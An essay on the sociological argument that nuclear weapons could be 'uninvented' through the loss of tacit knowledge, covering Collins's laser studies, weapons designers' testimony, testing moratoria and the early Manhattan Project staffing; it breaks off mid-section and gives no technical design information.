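# Tacit knowledge and whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

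## The claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Nuclear weapons are bombs that get their energy from splitting or joining atomic nuclei. The United States built the first ones in 1945, and nine states hold them today. A common objection to proposals to abolish them is that governments could dismantle every warhead but could not uninvent the weapons, because the knowledge of how to build them would remain.

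MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, disputed the view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argued that building a bomb takes skill that people have but cannot fully record in words, equations or diagrams. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* includes the argument as a chapter, *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. The chapter disputes the view of a group of prominent American defence scholars who had likened the bomb to the discovery of fire and written that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished".

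The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi put the claim more bluntly in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper piece for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. They called the belief that you can't uninvent the bomb "largely wrong" and closed with an appeal to act on disarmament. But they still made the claim conditional, writing that nuclear weapons can be uninvented to the extent that they depend on highly specific tacit knowledge. They added that later makers could reinvent the weapons, and that nothing in the research ruled out someone building a crude device fairly quickly. In the academic version they make no such appeal and consider only what would follow if weapons work stopped, leaving aside whether a halt is desirable or likely.

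### Material and know-how

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), a design, and people who can make and assemble the parts. For a state starting from nothing, Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* adds physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, sites for building and testing, and institutions able to manage large-scale construction.

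Producing the fissile material has usually taken most of the effort. At the peak of construction, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the uranium plant at Oak Ridge used more electricity in one year than Canada generated in the whole of the Second World War. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, needed several thousand staff. International controls also focus mostly on material. MacKenzie and Spinardi suspect that this is because material is so concrete. Inspectors can count and weigh it, unlike skill.

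The uninvention argument concerns only know-how, which is easy to confuse with the other barrier to building a bomb, obtaining fissile material. A state may spend fifteen years without getting a bomb because it cannot produce enough uranium, and the delay is then little evidence of how hard design is. A buyer who found fissile material on a black market would avoid the expense of producing it, and success would then depend heavily on how much the buyer still had to learn. This possibility was a concern in 1995, when there were alarming reports about controls in the former Soviet Union.

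### Knowing more than one can tell

Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words, symbols or files and copy without meeting. Much of this knowledge about nuclear weapons has been public for decades. The US government published a general history of the wartime project in 1945, and by the late 1980s an illustrated coffee-table book had covered the hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that widely copied explicit knowledge is permanent, short of a social catastrophe.

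The other kind is tacit knowledge, a term that comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. Someone can ride a bicycle well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. The cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular adjustments without attending to them. Turning full attention to the adjustments spoils the ride, much as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball.

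Polanyi accepted that a scientist could film a cyclist and write down what the muscles do, and he thought such studies useful in training. But he argued that a pupil who has the list must still find the knack of combining its items, which a teacher's words cannot supply. The rule for balancing is short: steer towards the side on which you are falling, in a curve that suits your speed and lean. Few riders could state it, and a beginner who has memorised it still falls off.

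Polanyi's other main example is medical. A textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but students cannot use the list until they have learned to recognise the symptoms in patients, alongside someone who already can. Much of what weapons designers do is closer to this than to cycling, since they describe their skill mainly as judgement, a sense of what will work and how far to trust a calculation. In *Types of Knowledge and Their Roles in Technology Transfer*, Gorman (2002) took up the uninvention idea and distinguished judgement from skills, and both from wisdom and from information, which archives keep well.

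MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 argument uses the term "tacit knowledge" loosely. They define it as knowledge that nobody has made fully explicit, adding "and perhaps cannot be" in brackets. The difference between knowledge that has not been written down and knowledge that cannot be is important, because it affects how permanent the loss would be and how far better instructions could prevent it.

### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

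The study that established tacit knowledge in the sociology of science was about lasers, not nuclear weapons. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser, which it had kept classified for two years. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. It was unusually easy to judge whether a laboratory had succeeded, because the laser either worked or did not.

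In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had hired somebody who had worked there. Even visits often failed and had to be repeated, because the hosts themselves did not know which features mattered. One laboratory gave another a set of equations for a component and the impression that it needed very fine machining, which the second laboratory found impossible. Yet a British group built a working laser after filing the part roughly to shape by hand, and an American group built one using lengths of banister rail.

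In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described another such detail. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood one heavy component on the bench, which left a wire too long for the laser to fire. Those who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the component up.

This evidence is limited because it concerns one device and a handful of laboratories, several of which saw each other as competitors and withheld information. The documents may also have been poor. In 2021 Collins recalled "very good information in the journals", but in 1974 he had written that the early articles did little more than claim priority, and some of the scientists thought them more misleading than helpful. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Some of the failures therefore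 happened because scientists withheld information, not because the knowledge could not be put into words.

A better test was just starting as Collins wrote. An American university laboratory had set out to follow a much fuller article, which included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. Its staff began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would end, and he declined to say that no laboratory could ever succeed from print, since one might always reinvent the device. A British laboratory and a French one had reached the more advanced version within six months of the Canadians.

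### Unsaid, bodily and shared

Collins later decided that he had been conflating different kinds of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he classifies them by what keeps people from putting the knowledge into words.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but it goes unsaid because someone is keeping it secret or doesn't realize that others need to be told. For example, a family whose front door opens only if you lift the handle may forget to mention this to a guest who borrows the key. One sentence would explain it, but until the guest hears it, they are as stuck as if the trick couldn't be explained at all.

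Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, like balancing on a bicycle. Laboratory scientists speak of colleagues with "magic hands", and since 2006 a journal has published films of experiments to try to pass on some of this skill (Zimmer 2026).

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. The usual examples are speaking a language and riding a bicycle through traffic, where a cyclist has to sense what drivers expect and will tolerate. People pick it up by living among others who have it, and they keep adjusting as the practice changes.

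In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins says that relational and somatic tacit knowledge could in principle be spelled out, but that collective tacit knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". He adds that the three kinds usually occur together. For instance, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but what counts as an acceptable loaf is a collective judgement. He also says that much of the knowledge the laser builders had lacked was relational.

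If most of the designers' tacit knowledge is relational, a patient interviewer could record it before they retire. The more of it is collective, the less of it an interviewer could record or very clear written answers could replace, whether a person or an AI system wrote those answers. The 1995 paper predates the three-way division of tacit knowledge and does not sort its evidence this way.

### Skill that moves into a machine

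Knowledge can also stop depending on personal skill without anyone writing it down. In what sociologists call black-boxing, engineers build the skill into a machine, program or product that other people buy and use without knowing how it works.

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times by repeated heating and cooling, shows how far this can go. Kary Mullis conceived it in 1983 at Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company. In the early version, the heat ruined the enzyme that did the copying, so somebody had to add fresh enzyme in every cycle. The case study *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property* describes this work as slow and laborious. The Cetus team then switched to a heat-resistant enzyme from a bacterium that lives in hot springs. In *A Memoir of Inventing Real-Time PCR and Developing the ABI 7700*,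 Higuchi recalls that the whole reaction could then run in a closed tube, and that the next aim was for a machine to detect the result without opening it.

In *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique* (1998), the sociologists Jordan and Lynch studied PCR as it was spreading and becoming routine. The grant record for their project, on Grantome, already describes a specialised experimental tool turning into an easy-to-use "black box" for sale to medical, forensic and research laboratories. By the time Tucker wrote *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, undergraduates and even advanced school pupils could do PCR. The University of Kent's *On opening some black boxes* (2012) calls the PCR machine a classic black box, which people trust without looking inside except in unusual settings such as a courtroom dispute over DNA evidence.

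Not every craft follows this pattern. Tucker cites the historian Helen Anne Curry's work on plant breeding between 1925 and 1955, when agricultural interests promised amateur gardeners that radiation and chemicals would soon let them create new varieties at home. New roses and orchids appeared, but the amateurs never acquired the technique. A black box also moves skill more than it eliminates it, because somebody still has to know how to build and repair the box.

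Calculation is the clearest example of how purchased equipment can make nuclear weapons easier to develop. Wartime staff spent a great deal of time doing calculations by hand that a computer now does automatically, and by 1995 anyone could buy machines as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. MacKenzie and Spinardi call it undeniable that such purchases make the task easier, but they doubt that the purchases remove the need for skill, largely because Iraq bought a great deal and still had no bomb by 1991.

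### The argument step by step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for uninvention runs roughly as follows.

1. Making a working nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge. *Empirical, and the premise for which MacKenzie and Spinardi gathered most of their evidence.*
2. Documents and files cannot carry all of that tacit knowledge; people acquire it by practice or from someone who has it. *True by definition, given what "tacit" means, though only for as long as the knowledge stays tacit.*
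3. Skills decay when people stop using them, and a skill that nobody passes on dies with the last person who has it. *Empirical, and fairly uncontroversial.*
4. If weapons design and production stopped for long enough, say two generations, nobody with the skill would be left. *Partly arithmetic about working lives, but empirical in assuming that no other occupation keeps the skill alive.*
5. Surviving papers, old weapons and machines for sale would not make up for the missing skill. *Empirical.*

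Therefore, after such a hiatus, anyone who wanted nuclear weapons would have to reinvent them and could not simply copy them.

The conclusion follows well enough, but its importance depends on how much tacit skill the bomb requires, how specific that skill is to weapons, and how long it takes to recover. The premises leave these questions open, and the dispute is over them. Nearly every technology involves some tacit knowledge, and if the bomb involved only a little, or a kind that good engineers recover in a few months, the conclusion would be true but hardly worth stating. MacKenzie and Spinardi draw on the wartime history of Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff, and the record of how other states got the bomb. They describe this evidence as strongly suggestive but "not conclusive".

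### What "uninvented" means

In this argument, uninventing a technology means losing the ability to make it, so that later makers have to work it out again. Uninvention would leave nuclear weapons possible to build, and it does not require anyone to forget nuclear physics or destroy the archives. According to the 1995 paper, rebuilding them would probably take considerable effort even for people with detailed records of the original work.

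Industrial societies lost the craft of flint knapping long ago, and some modern archaeologists believe they have recovered it. They had the old tools to study but no adequate instructions, so they worked by trial and error, and they cannot be sure they strike the stone as their ancestors did. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that regaining a lost skill is "not necessarily any easier" than acquiring it was the first time. This is plausible for flint knapping but probably too strong for nuclear weapons, as their own reservations imply.

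The claim matters in practice because of the time relearning would take. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and may steady an otherwise unstable situation. In a disarmed world with open borders and capable intelligence agencies, a government that needed years to relearn weapons design might well be caught before it finished, particularly if it also had to produce new fissile material. The same delay is a problem for the view that disarmed states could still deter each other by being ready to rebuild. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a paper by Ford with a section called "The Problem of Re-Learning". Ford allows that Jonathan Schell, a well-known writer on abolition, may be right that nobody can erase the knowledge from the world, but warns that a former nuclear state could still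 find it terribly hard to relearn.

### Three reservations

MacKenzie and Spinardi list three reasons not to overstate their own conclusion.

People now know that nuclear weapons can be built. A child who has seen an older sister ride a bicycle has not learned to ride, but knows that falling off doesn't prove riding is impossible. MacKenzie and Spinardi think this kind of knowledge mattered a great deal in the 1940s. French, German and Soviet physicists seem to have been less confident than their British and American colleagues, and the Soviet government moved from modest research to an all-out programme only after the American bombs had exploded. Later programmes could also drop lines of work that the Americans had pursued in parallel because they did not know which would succeed. No hiatus would erase this kind of knowledge, which contradicts none of the five premises but makes reinvention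 easier.

Workers in related industries have relevant skills. The most important of these industries is civil nuclear power, whose engineers handle similar materials and do similar calculations, but some non-nuclear military and industrial work overlaps too. This is a problem for premise 4. A ban on weapons would not close the power stations, so the two-generation period would never begin for any skills the two fields share.

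A crude weapon might take less skill to make. Every well-documented programme since 1945 treated its first bomb as a step towards a more advanced arsenal, so the historical record is a poor guide to how little skill a less ambitious maker would need. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a group with the fissile material could make a crude weapon without special resources. Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the hydrogen bomb, dismissed the idea of a bomb built in a garage as a myth. Taylor later signed a joint analysis in which he and his colleagues still considered a crude weapon possible, but put much more emphasis on the range of specialists involved and their hands-on experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi prefer this later account but concede that nobody can be certain, since no one is known to have tried. If a low-skill route did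 work, premise 1 would fail for crude weapons and hold only for sophisticated ones.

They judge none of the three reservations decisive. That seems fair if the question is whether tacit knowledge matters. It is harder to reconcile with the newspaper verdict that the common view is "largely wrong", because together the reservations cover much of what a determined state would want to recover.

### Giving up a technology without forgetting it

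An essay in Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, written after the film *Oppenheimer*, accepts that nobody can disinvent the bomb but argues that this doesn't matter. People often abandon technologies they still know how to make. The penny-farthing bicycle was popular in the 1870s and 1880s, and the Stanley company sold more than ten thousand steam cars between 1897 and 1927. The essay's military example is the hand mortar, a gun from the 1600s for firing lit grenades, which was about as dangerous to the soldier holding it as to the enemy. People stopped using all three without a treaty banning them or anyone losing the plans.

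The examples show that knowledge alone doesn't keep a technology in use, but they are weaker evidence that nuclear weapons will be abandoned. Better bicycles and cars replaced penny-farthings and steam cars, and the essay's own list of obsolete weapons runs from bronze to iron to steel. Nuclear weapons would have to be abandoned without a successor, because their owners had come to think them useless. The writers do think them nearly useless, but the governments that keep them evidently disagree, and the argument depends on those governments changing their minds. Abandonment is also easy to reverse while the skill survives, and suspicion that one rival was cheating could be enough to make a government rebuild its weapons.

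MacKenzie and Spinardi are nearer to this position than their title suggests. They write that loss of skill can be only one part of uninvention, which also requires control of fissile material and states that no longer want the weapon. They describe this change in what states want as a "translation" of interests, in which people replace old goals with new ones. The term comes from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that studies how inventors enlist allies. They also quote the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, for whom everything depends in the end on persuading nations that "their national security is better served without these weapons", and add that talk alone is unlikely to persuade them. They also told newspaper readers that lasting disarmament is ultimately a political problem and not a technical one.

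On this reading, the loss of skill follows the political decision and cannot replace it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, combines the two in an account where a state "unmakes" its weapons complex as its institutions close, the meaning of the weapons changes and tacit knowledge is gradually lost. A government that changed its mind a year after disarming could call back the same designers, but if the empirical premises hold, one that did so two generations later would first have to train new designers, with no experienced ones left to teach them.

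## What weapons designers say about their own work

Whether a disarmed state could train new designers from the files alone depends on what experienced designers know that isn't in the files. To find out, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, almost all of them American, between 1989 and 1991.

*Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* lists 20 interviewees from Los Alamos and 26 from Livermore, the Californian laboratory opened in 1952 as a second design centre and rival to Los Alamos. It also lists two retired members of Aldermaston, the British weapons establishment. Some interviewees had designed weapons and others were computing specialists. The two sociologists who did the interviews neither had nor sought security clearances, so they kept to unclassified matters. They could discuss how people design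 weapons, but not what any particular weapon contains.

MacKenzie and Spinardi began by interviewing laboratory members who were well known outside and worked outwards from them, which tilted the sample towards senior people. Each interview covered what the interviewee was willing to discuss, so nobody can work out what share of designers held a given view. They taped some interviews and took notes at others. They sent people the quotations they wanted to print, and three interviewees withdrew permission. They claim only "a degree of consensus" that explicit knowledge is not enough to design nuclear weapons.

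### How long it takes to make a designer

Interviewees said a new designer took five years to become useful, even with a background in the right areas of physics, and perhaps ten years to train fully. Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, much like apprentices. One interviewee estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure nearer seventy, with forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos.

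These figures are uncertain. The five-year figure comes from one person, Donald Westervelt of Los Alamos, and the ten-year figure from another, Art Hudgins of Livermore. MacKenzie and Spinardi quoted both from notes. Long training by itself is also weak evidence of tacit knowledge, since actuaries need years to qualify too and learn much of their trade from books.

Hudgins's evidence is more telling. He tried to write down everything a designer knows in a classified textbook and could not. Secrecy cannot explain the failure, because only people with clearances would have read the book. Nor can a lack of interest in helping newcomers, since the book was presumably meant to help them. The reason he gave, "It's too dynamic", could mean two things. He may have meant that designers' knowledge consists of responses to particular cases, which no general text can anticipate, or that the field moved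 faster than he could write. In the second case, a larger team publishing regular new editions might have managed. One man's attempt cannot show which reading is right, but the difference matters a great deal for whether better written answers could ever convey what designers know.

### Why simulation did not remove judgement

By the late 1980s weapons design had become more routine, and some of the staff found it bureaucratic or even dull. The interviewees thought judgement still mattered, even after decades of access to the fastest computers in the world. Their reasons have to do with how the simulations work.

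Designers call their simulation programs codes. A large American code of the period had between 100,000 and a million lines. The underlying physics was mostly well established and undisputed at the laboratories. The hard part was applying it to a particular object, because many processes happen at once and affect each other, and no computer could follow all of them exactly. Whoever wrote a code therefore had to decide what to approximate and what to leave out. One designer said that the codes accounted for 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half.

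To make up for the gaps, laboratory staff adjusted the quantities that theory could not supply until each code reproduced the results of earlier tests, and only then used it to predict new ones. Delmar Bergen of Los Alamos told the sociologists that test results still almost never matched the predictions exactly, and that designers thought a prediction pretty good if the yield, the energy the explosion released, came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a weapon fell well short for reasons nobody had yet been able to explain, or a code gave the right answer without anyone knowing why.

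Further nuclear tests resolved uncertainties in the designers' computer models more slowly than one might hope. An explosion destroys nearby sensors almost at once, and instruments in the most interesting places would have stopped the device from working, so tests mostly measured a total for the whole explosion. Several models could account for the same total, and one that fitted a current weapon might be badly wrong about a later one. The laboratories devoted between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests to studying the physics rather than trying out a weapon design, but interpreting the results of their codes still required expertise.

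Designers fill this gap with judgement. They also need judgement to decide how much it matters if a weapon has aged or if the factory made a part slightly differently. Much of this work is mundane. In the late 1980s, production plants sent Livermore's designers 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking whether a part with a nick or a scratch was still good enough. Discarding or fully testing every such part would have cost too much, so the designers had to judge which ones were acceptable.

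A faster computer can carry out a finer calculation, but it cannot supply physics that nobody has put into the code. The codes the interviewees knew were missing some physics, and it is unclear how much of it later work might add. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the boundary between explicit and tacit knowledge moves, so a description of design in 1990 may not apply to later design.

### The moratorium that began in 1958

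American designers had already worked without tests once, during a voluntary moratorium that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Some of the older interviewees remembered it well. With no explosions to check their work, designers came to depend on and trust their computer codes more. Charles McDonald of Livermore recalled that people started to believe their calculations, and that the young believed them most once the old-timers had left. His colleague Duane Sewell remembered people who took the codes as absolutely true and began "to lose touch with reality".

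The confidence did not last long after testing resumed. Doubts arose about how the designers had modelled the effects of ageing on stored weapons. The laboratories commissioned an underground test, which showed that the designers had severely underestimated those effects. Westervelt wrote in 1979 that "a cloud of then unknown proportions" had fallen over many American weapons.

MacKenzie and Spinardi use the episode to show what may happen to judgement when nothing corrects it. The evidence for this is good but mixed. The recollections came some thirty years later from people who valued testing, but the mistake about ageing was real. The episode does not show that experienced people would have avoided the mistake. Many of them were still at the laboratories during the moratorium, and senior staff began to leave only towards its end. No one had forgotten how to design a weapon, either. The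 moratorium is therefore better evidence that designers need tests than that their knowledge is lost when they die.

Designers raised the same worry again when a permanent test ban became a prospect. In 1993 Los Alamos marked its fiftieth anniversary by bringing together 22 leading current and retired members to discuss its future. One of them found it frightening that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially if they had designed them or wanted to please someone in Washington. The same speaker suggested that, without tests, the United States should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons altogether. Nobody disagrees in the published record of the discussion.

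### Interested witnesses

There is reason to distrust this testimony, because the laboratories had been fighting a comprehensive test ban for years and it suited them to argue that weapons depend on judgement, and judgement on tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this point themselves, and add that some of the testimony might be the self-justification of an elite whose jobs were at risk. Several of the strongest statements they cite about the need for judgement come from a report that Livermore scientists wrote for Congress in 1987, as part of the political argument over testing, rather than from private conversation.

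Even the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that design takes tacit knowledge. The chapter's notes point to Ray Kidder of Livermore and Carson Mark of Los Alamos. The computing specialists might have gained from telling visitors that their programs were good enough to replace tests, but none of them did, and some gave detailed reasons for thinking that the programs were not.

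The reply about the minority is stronger, because their interest ran the other way. The designers also did not claim to need judgement equally for everything. They had more confidence in calculation for the fusion stage of a hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb that sets it off, and they would have had little reason to volunteer this if they wanted all their work to sound mysterious. So they probably meant what they said, but they could still have been wrong, because whole professions can overrate their own intuition. Comparing senior designers' forecasts with those of the computer codes, or of novices, would provide much stronger evidence, but the interviews contain no such comparison.

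A harder objection is that these designers had worked on especially demanding weapons. For decades the armed forces had wanted more explosive power from smaller and lighter warheads, and the two laboratories had competed to provide it. This led to designs that some of the staff called "near the cliff", meaning that slight changes in conditions could greatly affect performance. Everyone agreed that such weapons required experienced judgement. It was less clear that simpler ones did, and Carl Haussmann of Livermore described much of the physics as quite forgiving.

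All but the oldest of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees knew only sophisticated weapons, and the two sociologists concede that such experience does not necessarily carry over to basic ones. The interviews are therefore fairly good evidence about what it takes to maintain an arsenal like the American one, or to design the next weapon in the series, but poor evidence about the minimum skill needed to build a first bomb. For that, the sociologists turned to the history of other states' programmes.

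### A community, not a few dozen experts

Designers were only a small part of the weapons laboratories' staff. The anthropologists Hugh Gusterson and Laura McNamara spent long periods among weapons scientists, and both paid more attention to how the community worked than to what its leading members knew.

Gusterson did fieldwork at Livermore in the late 1980s. One designer told him that perhaps one in twenty proposed ideas would be scheduled for a nuclear test, and that he had seen "men all in tears" over how colleagues received their proposals. *Nuclear Rites* (1996) compares tests to rites of passage, in which a scientist who had defended an idea through review, helped to build the device and watched it work gained new standing among colleagues and new confidence that people could predict and control these weapons. If that is right, tests produced designers as well as data, and a halt to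 testing would stop the supply of such designers even if every file survived.

McNamara studied Los Alamos in the years after the last American test. Staff there had worried since 1992 that crucial skills were disappearing as colleagues retired. McNamara emphasised that testing was joint work, which had regularly brought people from different parts of the laboratory together to work on a single object by a fixed date. The laboratory's new mission was to look after old weapons, but the people who worked on them were still adjusting to the loss of the experiments around which they had organised their working lives.

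Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the people who worked on underground tests shows how varied their backgrounds were. One group made sure that underground explosions stayed underground. A later member called a scientist named Brownlee "a mentor to all" of the laboratory's specialists in this work who came after him. After Brownlee, astrophysicists commonly joined the group, since they already studied nuclear processes and how these affect their surroundings. A quality engineer named Kroggel arrived in 1986 through a contractor that belonged to the airline Pan Am and helped with engineering and maintenance. The mentoring fits the idea that skill passes from person to person. But the astrophysicists brought some of that skill from outside weapons work, where it would survive.

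In 2007 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist working at Los Alamos, took up the uninvention argument. He found that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread across many specialties, and that coordinating them is itself a skill. For example, an engineer who finds a scratched part has to know that a designer should look at it, and has to describe it in a way the designer can use. The designer has to know enough about the factory to tell a harmless irregularity from an early sign of a problem. Neither could learn to do this just by studying their own subject further. This skill is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, the hardest kind to record before people retire.

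Sims also disagreed that the laboratories had been losing their knowledge since the tests stopped. He thought it had been transformed by stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains American weapons without explosive tests. Younger staff were learning to reason from simulations, smaller experiments and old test data, and to work with one another in new ways. They did not know what their predecessors had known, but they were not ignorant of the weapons they maintained.

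This seriously qualifies the 1995 argument, which tends to treat skill as something a generation either passes on or loses when it dies. But Sims was writing only fifteen years after the last test, when many veterans were still available to ask. A laboratory that must vouch for its weapons without testing them also has good reason to describe its expertise as "transformed" rather than "lost", just as the designers of 1990 had reason to stress how much they needed tests. The existence of a new kind of expertise does not show that it is equally good at the old task.

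Sims made one large exception, accepting that nuclear weapons could be uninvented within a generation or two if the government closed the whole weapons complex, because nothing would remain to renew the knowledge. Although Sims was criticizing MacKenzie and Spinardi, they hardly differ on this point, and they suggested almost exactly the same period. This exception also fits Ritchie's account of how a state unmakes its weapons complex. An institution with recruits, a budget and real weapons to work on keeps the ability to make them alive. A halt in testing while all of that continues is much milder than the hiatus in the uninvention argument, so it cannot show what such a hiatus would do.

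### Thirty-four years without a test explosion

The last American nuclear test, called Divider, took place on 23 September 1992. Wallace recounts in *Nuclear Weapons Testing* that President George H. W. Bush announced a moratorium shortly afterwards and President Clinton extended it indefinitely. Under the stewardship that replaced testing, staff inspect stored weapons, study how the materials behave in experiments that produce no nuclear explosion, and feed the results into simulations, which they also check against records of earlier tests. After a year-long assessment, the directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, sign an annual letter on the reliability of the stockpile.

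The halt still appears to hold in late 2026, though its future looks less certain than before. In the autumn of 2025, President Trump directed the Department of War (the Pentagon) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. It does so constantly, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean a return to explosive tests, others thought it was about missiles, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter.

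Since then the government has carried out at least one large underground blast in Nevada, on 30 September 2026, using chemical explosives. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which runs the weapons programme within the Department of Energy, said the purpose was to improve the country's ability to detect small nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, cites as background an allegation that China has been testing in secret.

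Experts quoted by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and have a chance to catch up. The United States has records of about a thousand tests, far more than most of its rivals, so although new tests would help American designers, they might help others more. This argument against testing depends on much of what the designers said in 1990, that explosions provide knowledge other countries have not managed to gain by calculation or reading.

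The number of people who learned from those explosions has fallen steeply. In 2000, about fifty people in the country had both the know-how to make a weapon and the memory of tests, according to an article on the website of the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico. Half the Los Alamos designers with such experience were in their mid-fifties and likely to retire within four years. For several years after 1992, little effort had gone into recruiting successors or passing on what the veterans knew. John Pedicini, at 43 one of the youngest designers at Los Alamos, described passing on this knowledge as a race.

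Thomas D'Agostino, who headed the NNSA from 2007 to 2013, later put the number of scientists with testing experience in the low to middle teens. Brannen reported in *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking* that all of them would have retired from government in about five years. If so, the last would have left by about 2018. A few may have stayed longer, since someone who was 28 at the time of Divider is only 62 now. But there can hardly be more than a handful still at work in late 2026, and the youngest of them had little time to gain experience before the tests ended. The laboratories can still consult retired designers and have recorded many of their recollections, so the country is nearer the end of the first generation without tests than the end of the second.

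The United States is modernising its nuclear weapons and the factories that make them. Ambrose, writing for the American Institute of Physics around 2023, reported that the three weapons laboratories had grown by thousands of staff in a few years and that their directors were now mainly concerned with retaining them. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi had expected that the laboratories might become mere custodians of old weapons, and thought it far from clear that the main nuclear powers would commission new types in the foreseeable future. The modernisation and hiring look much more like Sims's account than like a dying craft, although the recruits have never taken part in a nuclear test and few of their colleagues have.

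It is harder to judge what simulation has achieved in those years. It has allowed the directors to keep vouching for the stockpile for three decades, which many designers in 1990 doubted anyone could do responsibly. But the letters are a record of the laboratories' confidence, which was also high in 1960. The codes and computers are much better now, and experiments on materials and components check many parts of the codes, but nobody has checked the codes as a whole against a nuclear explosion since 1992.

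Laser fusion, a neighbouring field with public results, gives some reason for caution. Livermore built a giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, partly to study fusion for the weapons programme. Simulations had indicated that the laser would ignite a small capsule of fusion fuel in a campaign that ended in 2012, but it fell well short. It succeeded in December 2022, after ten years in which scientists could fire the laser, compare the result with the prediction and try again. Weapons designers cannot do this with a complete weapon while the halt in nuclear testing lasts.

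## How each new nuclear state learned to build the bomb

The history of new programmes is a better guide to what a first bomb requires than the American designers' testimony, because some teams began with a full description of a working bomb and others had to create their own design. If documents were enough, a team with a proven design should have finished far sooner than the people who invented it, and built the same weapon. If much of the skill was tacit, the team would have had to work out a lot of it again, and might have built something different even when it meant to copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi test both predictions in *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*.

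### A laboratory for forty people

The wartime American Manhattan Project had no earlier bomb programme to learn from, but it had good physics. In April 1943 the theorist Robert Serber gave the first recruits to Los Alamos five lectures that already contained the essential idea of the weapon. Some physicists thought the rest would be trivial. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought a bomb would be easy to put together once the plutonium was available.

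The people setting up Los Alamos were nearly as optimistic. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, wrote that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley drew up a plan for the whole laboratory, with 12 people in theory, 26 in experiments and five secretaries. Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, about 70 times Manley's total.

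Part of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors. Much of the rest came from practical jobs that had looked simple. The physicists had expected to buy one major component from the armed forces, for instance, but ended up doing most of the design and testing themselves. In the first half of 1944 they also discovered that plutonium from the reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied before. They had to abandon one of their planned weapons, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning. Los Alamos had begun as something like a large university physics department, but it became an engineering organisation in which most people had one narrow task.

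The failed forecast is good evidence that knowing the physics was not enough, but weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. Nobody had yet measured how reactor plutonium behaved, and once it was measured, anyone could write the result in a report. Other gaps may have been textbook knowledge that metallurgists and engineers had and physicists lacked. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this possibility. They think the history points against it, but add that historians had not studied the project with this question in mind.

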